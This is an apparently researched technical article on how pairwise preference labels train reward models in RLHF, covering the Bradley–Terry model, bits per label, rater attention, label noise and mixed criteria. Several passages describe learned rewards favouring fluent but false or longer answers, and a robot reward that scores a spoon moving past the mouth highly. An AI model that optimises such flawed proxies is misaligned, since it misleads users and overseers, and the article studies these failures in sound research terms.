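# The limits of holistic pairwise preference labels as a training signal

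## How pairwise preference labels train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a *pairwise preference label*. A *reward model* learns from many thousands of these labels to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model being trained, called the *policy*, learns to produce answers that score highly. The rater's judgment is *holistic*, meaning that it covers the whole answer and every criterion at once (accuracy, completeness, tone and so on), and the rater gives no reason for it.

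Learning from preferences dates to 2011, when two groups proposed it independently, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced deep neural networks to the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), working with simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then extended it to requests of every kind in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

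RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference labels mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

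### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy.

Someone asks a chatbot whether food cooks faster at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. The developer has the model answer twice, and the answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Answer A is two sentences long. It states that food probably cooks more slowly, at least when boiled, because the boiling water is cooler, and it suggests allowing some extra time. Answer B opens with an unqualified yes and runs to a page of bullet points on pasta, rice and eggs. It correctly explains that water comes to the boil sooner at altitude, then concludes that food is ready sooner. The rater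 picks B, although its conclusion is false. Food in boiling water can get no hotter than the water, so it cooks more slowly when the water is cooler.

The pairs come from different sources. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at every turn, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. Chat products also show ordinary users two answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on that practice, follows the usual dataset format of a prompt, two answers and a label.

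The reward model starts as a language model. Developers add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and an answer, then train the model to predict which answer raters chose. To gather labels faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers per prompt and split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. Their comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

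In the last step, the policy answers new prompts and the reward model scores each answer, with no person involved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts for this step. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions because the reward model scored the rest. The policy is therefore trained only on the reward model's estimate of the rater's judgment.

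### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. For the altitude question it reads:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives answer A, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The score difference is the *log odds* of the choice, the logarithm of the chance that the rater picks A divided by the chance that the rater picks B. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance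 that one beats the other.

Training looks for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one label the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.1. The formula gives B a 43% chance of winning. The rater picked B, so the loss is −log 0.43, or about 0.85. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's, with a gradient proportional to 0.57, the probability the model gave to A winning. Once B leads by 1, that probability has fallen to 0.27 and the loss to 0.31. The calculation uses only the two scores and the rater's choice, and has no term for boiling water.

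Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add 5 to both, and every predicted probability stays the same. The added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because raters do not compare an answer about altitude with an answer about tax. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this exactly: two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where f depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. They also produce the same best policy, which follows from what the policy maximises, namely the average of:

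r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

In this expression π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Stiennon and colleagues include it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, which drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, but the difference in reward between two answers still affects their odds. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's and β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies the starting model's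 odds of B over A by e², about 7.4.

A score therefore has no zero point that means "acceptable" or "correct". Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, but the labels did not require this convention. If both altitude answers had been wrong, the rater would still have picked one, and the record would have looked the same.

Rafailov and colleagues used this result to build direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the same labels without a separate reward model. The method scores each answer by β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], which measures how much more likely the policy is to produce that answer than the starting model was. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on these scores.

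*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which the formula holds for human raters. Every answer has a fixed true value, each rater perceives it with some personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution centred on zero. Individual mistakes then average out unless most raters share them. If most raters believe that food cooks faster on a mountain, the fitted scores will favour B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make careless mistakes even when one option is far better.

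Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models are trained on sparse comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing language models, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to rely on features that answers in the dataset share. They also argue that the Bradley–Terry formula is optional. An ordinary binary classifier can replace it, because optimising the policy only requires a reward model that puts answers in the right order.

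When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness labels alone, the models' scores predicted raters' choices at very nearly the rates the formula implies. But this only measures accuracy about raters, and a model that confidently scores B above A would count as accurate in this sense. The same paper includes a case similar to the altitude example, with a prompt about how US presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a polished account of the Electoral College with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 for a majority). The reward models scored the polished answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this failure may have occurred because researchers wrote both answers by hand, whereas the training text was model-generated.

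### Why comparisons became the standard

One attraction of pairwise labels was speed. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and answered the average query in three to five seconds. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. A backflip is a good example of a goal that people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate through a robot's joints or write down as a formula. These timings do not carry over to text, because a page of bullet points takes longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch, and even longer to check.

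Comparisons also don't require raters to share a scale. A strict rater may give three out of five to an answer that a lenient one gives five, and the two can still agree on which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tried replacing the comparisons with exact scores from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Because a program supplied the scores, the test measured how the format affects learning without the inconsistency of human scoring.

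Preference labels can also be used for tasks with no answer key. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation because they thought its quality was hard to quantify without human judgment, and ROUGE, the automatic measure then in use, had a reputation for tracking that judgment poorly. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No program can settle that, but most readers will have a preference, including those who could not have written either poem.

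Developers also used the format for prompts other than poems. Open-ended question answering made up 12.4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. The altitude question would have belonged in that category, and a rater could have looked up the correct answer. Raters were told to consider truthfulness, but they still provided a ranking for training, just as they did for a story about a frog. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", and lists written critiques and marks on individual words among the alternatives.

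### What the stored label leaves out

After the rater chooses, the dataset contains the altitude question, answers A and B, and a label preferring B, but not the rater's reason. The rater may have believed B's claim about cooking times, liked its bullet points, or taken A's "probably" for ignorance. Most of B could be sound except for one inference, but the label applies to the whole answer and does not show where the error is.

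The label also doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred B. It is the same whether the rater hesitated for a minute or never considered A. The Bradley–Terry model can recover strength from how often raters choose each response, but not from a single rater's choice. If 73 out of 100 raters chose B, for example, that would imply that B's score is about 1 higher than A's.

Some of the information that raters record is not used to train the reward model. Anthropic's interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences, then treated the rest as equal. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the grades in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters chose among four, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and an extra term in the loss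 encouraged a wider score gap for higher grades. Llama 3 dropped the term because the gains shrank with scale. OpenAI's raters also marked whether an answer contained invented facts, but they did so when evaluating models, and the reward model's loss used only the order of preference.

Critics of pairwise preference labels make two separate complaints. The first is that each label carries little information, because a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, however carefully the rater read them. The second is that the label mixes criteria, so a rater who prefers response B for its layout and one who prefers it for its claim about cooking times give the same label. Collecting more labels eases the first problem but may not ease the second. If raters generally favour polish over accuracy, ten times as many labels will only measure that preference more precisely.

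## How much information one comparison carries

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely beforehand. For training a reward model, the useful part of a label's one bit is what it tells us about which answer is really better. Raters make mistakes, so the useful part is less than one bit. Published rates of agreement between raters give a rough idea of how much less.

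### From rater agreement to bits

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and that a rater picks the better one with probability a. The *mutual information* between the label and the truth, meaning the amount by which the label reduces uncertainty, is then:

I = 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H(a) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A perfect rater leaves no uncertainty, so the label carries a full bit, while a label from a rater who is right half the time carries no information. As accuracy drops from 100%, information falls much faster, and a label from a rater who is right 90% of the time carries only 0.53 bits.

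Most prompts have no answer key, so papers report how often two raters agree. If both raters have accuracy a and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, so each label carries about 0.36 bits, compared with 1 bit if raters made no errors.

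Bai and colleagues reported "poor average agreement" of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 examples. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 76% and 0.20 bits per label, but it assumes the two groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time and each of their labels carried 0.05 bits. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared crowdworkers with one another and found 61.65% agreement on a single overall preference, which implies 0.18 bits per label.

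Such labels can be slow to produce. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, spent about three minutes on each comparison and agreed 67% of the time on average. At that pace, an annotator produces about 20 labels an hour, or four to seven bits at 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label.

The calculation also treats every pair as equally hard. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the most difficult comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. In an extreme case, 46% of pairs might be obvious to everyone while raters choose at random on the rest. Agreement would again be 73%, but each label would carry an average of 0.46 bits for someone who could tell which pairs were obvious, and 0.16 bits for someone who could not.

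A bias that raters share makes all these figures too high. If two raters both wrongly believe that food cooks faster on a mountain, both pick answer B, and their agreement raises the formula's estimate of accuracy. Suppose raters share such a bias on 15% of pairs, and pick the worse answer on those pairs as often as they pick the better answer on the rest. Agreement stays at 73%, but accuracy drops from 84% to 74% and the information per comparison drops from 0.36 bits to 0.17. Bai and colleagues describe a likely case, in which crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though one click would have revealed the error.

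Independent errors, by contrast, tend to cancel when several people judge the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that one labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labelers 77% of the time. If errors were fully independent, the majority's agreement would be expected to reach 78% or 79%, so much of the disagreement in that dataset looks like ordinary noise. Mistakes that labelers and researchers share would not show up in this check. High agreement also doesn't always mean high accuracy. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which the formula would convert to 0.83 bits, but people who have discussed a pair no longer err independently.

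### Attention and the true quality gap

An accuracy figure gives no reason for the errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, attributes many of them to limited attention. Raters have little time, so they notice what is cheap to check, such as fluency, length and format, and can miss what takes effort. For a given pair the model is:

log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the true quality gap, the difference in value between A and B that a rater would find after weighing everything relevant. Attention, β ≥ 0, multiplies this gap and sets how strongly it affects the choice. The default tendency, η, is any pull towards one answer because of its position, format or some other conspicuous feature. If β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair, the equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with true quality as the score.

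The equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. Someone who maximises expected payoff minus κ times the information taken in will choose with log odds equal to a prior tendency plus the payoff difference divided by κ. Attention is then 1/κ, so it is high when the relevant evidence is easy to examine. Xing uses the theory to motivate the equation and assumes that it holds for comparisons in general.

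Suppose A, the honest but short answer about altitude, is better than B by 2. A rater with an attention of 1 picks A 88% of the time. If attention is 0.1, because the rater does not stop to think about boiling water, the rater picks A 55% of the time. If B's page of bullet points also creates a default tendency of −1, the rater picks A 31% of the time, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only confirm the wrong order.

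When attention and the default tendency are both zero, the rater is tossing a coin. The labels split 50–50 and are as unpredictable as labels can be, yet their mutual information with the quality gap is zero. This conflicts with a familiar rule that near-even comparisons are the most informative. The rule comes from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. For one label about Δ, with η and β known, it equals:

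β² q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A

The factor q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½, but the product can still be arbitrarily small because of the factor β². The split alone does not determine β.

The formula also implies that information falls with the square of attention. Suppose A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by an amount δ, and there is no default tendency. When βδ is small, the rater picks the better answer with probability about ½ + βδ/4. A label that is right with probability ½ + ε carries about 2ε²/ln 2 bits, so this one carries about (βδ)²/(8 ln 2). Reducing attention tenfold, from βδ = 0.2 to βδ = 0.02, reduces the information a hundredfold, from 0.007 bits to 0.00007.

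Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels. The question is how many independent labels it takes to decide whether the gap is +δ or −δ with at most a probability α of error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most (βδ)²/2 between one label under +δ and one under −δ. It adds up over independent labels, and no test can reach error α until the total is at least 2(1 − 2α)². Dividing one by the other gives:

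n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)²

For an error of 5%, the minimum number of labels is 3.24 divided by the square of attention times gap. That is 81 labels if attention times gap is 0.2, and 8,100 if it is 0.02. No method of analysis can work with fewer. Simple methods need more, and a majority vote would need about 270 labels in the first case and 27,000 in the second. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

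The bound depends only on the product βδ, so it does not distinguish pairs that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two versions of answer A that differ by a few words might have a gap of 0.2, which the rater sees in full. Answers A and B might have a gap of 2, of which the rater notices a tenth. Raters pick the better answer 55% of the time in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference of 0.2 for both. That score is correct for the close pair, where a mistake would matter little, but it understates the hidden pair's gap tenfold. Labels alone cannot separate attention from quality or from the default tendency. Xing argues that hidden pairs matter most for alignment because they include fluent but subtly misleading answers.

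To see how much attention might vary, Xing analysed an experiment that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap was known exactly. The choices followed a logistic curve whose slope, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. For nearly equal bars, one choice by the most sensitive participant therefore carried as much information as 36 choices by the least sensitive. The slope depends on eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging an angle is far simpler than judging a page of text. The experiment makes large differences between raters plausible, but it did not measure them in preference data for language models.

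### One verdict for hundreds of words

Each label applies to a whole answer, so its information is spread across all the words. Bai and colleagues took one score from the reward model at the end of each answer, and Ouyang and colleagues also gave the policy one quality reward per answer. If a label carries 0.36 bits and the answer has 400 words, the average is less than a thousandth of a bit per word.

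At 0.36 bits, one label carries far too little information to locate an error. Suppose B has 20 sentences and exactly one is wrong. Identifying that sentence takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, about as much as a dozen labels contain. But a dozen more labels on the same pair would not identify it, since each would again apply to the whole answer. The reward model can learn which sentence is wrong only indirectly, from other pairs in which true and false statements of that kind appear separately.

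Policy training has a similar problem. A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). Simple reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the gradient of that sum by one number, so they push every token's probability in the same direction. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), that number is essentially the predicted chance that the answer beats a rival, minus one half. If an answer has a predicted 73% chance of winning, the update rule multiplies the gradient for every token by 0.23, including tokens that state a falsehood.

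InstructGPT's algorithm adds a value function, which estimates the eventual reward from each point in the answer, so it can credit some tokens more than others. But the value function learns from the same rewards, one per answer. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) observe in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* that the reward model has to spread what it learned from whole items over every token. Much of the misplaced credit should average out over thousands of answers, because an irrelevant phrase turns up in both winning and losing answers, but an error that usually appears in winning answers will continue to be credited.

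### Why a few bits may be enough

Raters do judge that models improve when trained on such labels, so the labels evidently carry enough information to produce that improvement. One explanation is that pretrained language models already represent many features of text, including tone, relevance and perhaps plausibility, so the labels only have to indicate which features to reward. Picking one of a million candidate reward functions takes about 20 bits. At 0.36 bits each, about 55 labels would provide that much information, provided that every label was relevant to the choice and none repeated what another had already shown.

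Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) provide some support for this view in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on subsets of four public preference datasets. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset were often enough, and adding more sometimes lowered the score. Models trained on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than models trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. They conclude that a dataset's composition may matter more than its size.

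Developers also collect many labels. Bai and colleagues gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. At 0.20 bits per label, and ignoring any repetition, that makes about 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes. That would store very little text, but it is a lot of information for choosing among features that a model already has.

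A stronger argument comes from experiments that deliberately corrupt the labels. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected training pairs. They report that performance was essentially unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. Their figures are somewhat less favourable. With 30% flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. These percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing is right half the time. If peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, while keeping 95% would mean a respectable 66%.

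The tolerance has a simple explanation. If raters would pick an answer with probability p, and a random share ρ of labels is flipped, the data will show that answer winning with probability:

½ + (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½)

Flipping 30% of labels (ρ = 0.3) shrinks an answer's lead over an even split to 40% of its original size but doesn't reverse it. With enough data, the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, only with less confidence. Shen and colleagues observed this drop in confidence when they added noise, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%. A label that carried 0.36 bits before flipping carries about 0.05 afterwards. Datasets that lose almost six sevenths of their information and still yield 95% of peak accuracy probably contained far more labels than the ranking required.

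Trained policies show a similar pattern. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), policies trained by direct preference optimisation on Anthropic's data won 84.5% of comparisons when trained on the original labels and 79.6% when 40% of the labels were flipped. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a similar limit. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved performance at 45% noise but reduced it at 50%, where the labels were random.

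These results show that reward models can still learn when raters are careless, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when raters make the same mistake. If more than half of raters wrongly prefer a certain kind of answer, ρ exceeds 0.5 for those pairs, the factor (1 − 2ρ) turns negative, and the reward model learns the reverse order. Evidence on milder patterns of error is mixed. *Impact of Preference Noise* found that three types of simulated noise did similar harm at equal rates. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a label being flipped depended on features of the pair, and the performance of direct preference optimisation fell rapidly as flips became more common. A method that estimated each pair's chance of being flipped lost less performance.

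### Better pairs, rankings and response times

Developers can also try to get more information from each label by asking about pairs whose outcome is uncertain, since a label that anyone could have predicted adds nothing. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with hidden values and a rater who compared them imperfectly. Their best scheme repeatedly paired the items that looked most evenly matched, and it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model using random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. In real preference data, though, the pairs that look evenly matched include some whose difference is hidden, and a rule that seeks out even matches will use labels on them.

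Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a more discriminating rule. Their policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the outcome of every possible pairing. The system then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The first pair is also evenly matched, but the networks can all predict that, so a label would add no information.

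With this rule and continual updating of both models, training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched conventional training on 200,000. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends the fitted curves well beyond their data. Part of the gain came from the updating, since a version that updated continually but picked pairs at random also beat conventional training.

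All the labels in this experiment came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model whose scores went through the Bradley–Terry formula. In Xing's terms, attention was constant and there was no default tendency, so the simulation contained no hidden pairs. Xing proves that the limits on learning also apply when each new pair is chosen using earlier labels, and argues that choosing pairs well cannot make up for a rater's lack of attention.

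Other studies also found that the usual way of drawing pairs is wasteful. In the simulations in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), pairs chosen to be informative led to better policies than pairs sampled according to the starting model's probabilities. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward, taken from a wide range of answers. They also found that labels were more useful when raters compared answers to different prompts, comparisons that standard preference data does not include.

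A ranking can yield more information per answer read than a single comparison, because the rater compares each answer with several others. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways and nine in 362,880, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 bits for nine. That is about two bits per answer for a ranking of nine, against at most half a bit for a single comparison. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine also carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because some pairs follow from others. If A beat B and B beat C, then A beat C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, this redundancy led the reward model to overfit after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

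The time a rater takes is another source of information, and it costs almost nothing to record. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem nearly equal. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with some random noise until it reaches a threshold for one choice or the other. The reward gap r sets the average speed. With both thresholds one unit from the start:

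P(A preferred to B) = σ(2r) and average decision time = tanh(r) / r

When r rises from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing A barely changes, from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by 31%. Response times therefore help most where choices are nearly unanimous, because those choices reveal little about the strength of the preference. For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their method also did better in tests on synthetic data and on preferences between images. In the tilted-bar experiment, too, a choice carried 0.33 bits about the gap but only 0.0001 bits about its size, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about its size.

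It is doubtful so far that response time is a useful measure of preference strength for text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by response time, separately for each rater so that slow readers do not distort the result. On simulated data, this method needed only 61–83% as many comparisons to match a Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, a dataset of real judgments of text from 227 crowdworkers, response time was not a useful signal. The crowdworkers had also filled in reasons and other ratings, which may have obscured the link between time and strength. Agreement among the four raters of each pair worked better. It raised the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 3 points and matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed four raters. A test on simpler labelling tasks would need new data, because standard preference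 datasets do not include response times (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026).

The workshop paper *Comparing Comparisons* proposes showing raters two pairs, asking which is easier to judge, and then having them judge that one. Their choice of pair shows which preference is stronger, and they can skip the harder comparison.

Response times and ease of judgment both measure how clear the choice seems to the rater. Someone who is impressed by B's bullet points and picks it at a glance finds the pair easy, so either method would record a strong preference for B even though its conclusion is false.

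## How one overall verdict mixes several criteria

Two answers usually differ in several respects, and a rater has to combine all of them into one choice. A weighted sum is a simple model of this. For the altitude question, let S be the rater's overall leaning towards answer A:

S = w₁ · Δaccuracy + w₂ · Δcompleteness + w₃ · Δlength + w₄ · Δtone + noise

Each Δ is A's level on a criterion minus B's, and each weight w is how much that criterion matters to the rater. The rater picks A if S is positive and B if S is negative, so the label records only the sign of S.

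Suppose A leads B by 2 on accuracy but trails by 1 on completeness, by 2 on length and by 1 on tone, because its "probably" sounds unsure. A rater who gives these criteria weights of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 gets a total of 1.3, leaving out noise, and picks A. A second rater, with weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, gets −0.6 and picks B. A third might care about accuracy above all but believe B's false conclusion, and so give the same label as the second.

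Asking more people about the same pair would show how large the total is. If the noise is logistic and everyone shares the second set of weights, 35% of raters pick A, which implies a total of −0.6. Many other sets of weights also give −0.6, but if the weights were constant, four suitably varied pairs would be enough to solve for all four. In practice the weights change from prompt to prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use a similar weighted sum and note that accuracy should count for far more than politeness when the question is factual. A Bradley–Terry reward model is not given these weights. They argue that if most winning answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness on every prompt.

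The same paper measures how often a correct verdict comes with a poor reason. Language models compared pairs of answers and explained their choices, and another model checked the explanations against critiques written by people. Among correct verdicts, the explanation was judged flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though some of these explanations may have made reasonable points that the human critic didn't raise. Correct results with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, because guessing the right number is harder than guessing which of two answers is better.

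### When the better answer is usually the longer one

In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, the better answer is the longer one in 80 pairs and the shorter one in 20. Raters pick the better answer 75% of the time in both groups.

A rule that always favours quality and a rule that always favours length make the same predictions on 80 of the 100 pairs, and each matches 60 of those labels. On the other 20 pairs, where the rules disagree, the quality rule matches 15 labels and the length rule matches 5. The totals are therefore 75 for quality and 65 for length, and the whole difference comes from those 20 pairs.

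Suppose the long answers in those 20 pairs contain errors that take some work to notice. Raters' accuracy stays at 75% on the 80 pairs but drops on the 20.

| Raters' accuracy on the 20 pairs | Labels matched by favouring quality | Labels matched by favouring length |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 65 |
| 60% | 72 | 68 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 40% | 68 | 72 |
| 25% | 65 | 75 |

In the last row, raters still pick the better answer in 65 of 100 pairs, but length predicts their choices better than quality does.

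A reward model can also score both features. Let u be the points an answer gets for being better and v the points for being longer. The better answer leads by u + v in the 80 pairs where it is longer and by u − v in the 20 where it is shorter. Accuracy of 75% corresponds to log odds of 1.10, so if raters are equally accurate in both groups, u is 1.10 and v is zero. If accuracy on the 20 pairs drops to 60%, u falls to 0.75 and v rises to 0.35, and at 50% both are 0.55. The model therefore rewards length as soon as raters are less accurate on the 20 pairs than on the 80, even if most of their labels on the 20 are still correct.

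More labels of the same kind help only if raters are right more than half the time on the 20 pairs. At 60% accuracy, a batch of 100 pairs has about a one in four chance of showing a tie or a lead for length. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, that chance is below 1%. At 40% accuracy, a batch of 100 has a 13% chance of showing a lead for quality by luck, and this chance also falls below 1% with 1,000 pairs.

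Correlation between criteria can make a reward model less accurate on pairs where that correlation changes, even if raters overlook nothing. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used a dataset that scores answers separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed preference labels from these scores, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and trained reward models on only the text and labels. When the criteria had a correlation of 0.9 in training, the models correctly predicted 67.6% of labels on new pairs with the same correlation, but 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. When the criteria were uncorrelated in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%, so about half of the gap was present even without the training correlation. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, and models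 trained at 0.6 scored 67.8% and 59.7%.

The two criteria were never perfectly correlated, so enough data could in principle have separated them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the failure as statistical, because pairs that distinguished the criteria were too rare.

Reward models can show *causal confusion*, which means that they rely on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preferences each, labelled using a known true reward. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples,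 the spoon approached from the front of the face. The reward model had learned to favour that direction of movement, so it gave even higher scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the head.

On a reaching task, the learned reward had a test accuracy of 96.6%, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, drastically improved the result. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test pairs had the same correlations as the training pairs. These success rates don't transfer to language models, which are far more complex than robots with a few numerical inputs, but held-out accuracy is a weak check for language models too.

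### What the labels cannot identify

The 100-pair example assumes that someone knows which answers are really better. A developer usually has only the labels, and Xing proves that these aren't enough to separate the default tendency η, attention β and the true quality gap Δ in the log odds η + βΔ.

In the earlier example, A was better by 2, but only 31% of raters picked it (log odds of −0.8) because attention was low and B had bullet points. With no default tendency, the labels would look the same if B were better by 0.8 and attention were 1, or if B were better by 8 and attention were 0.1.

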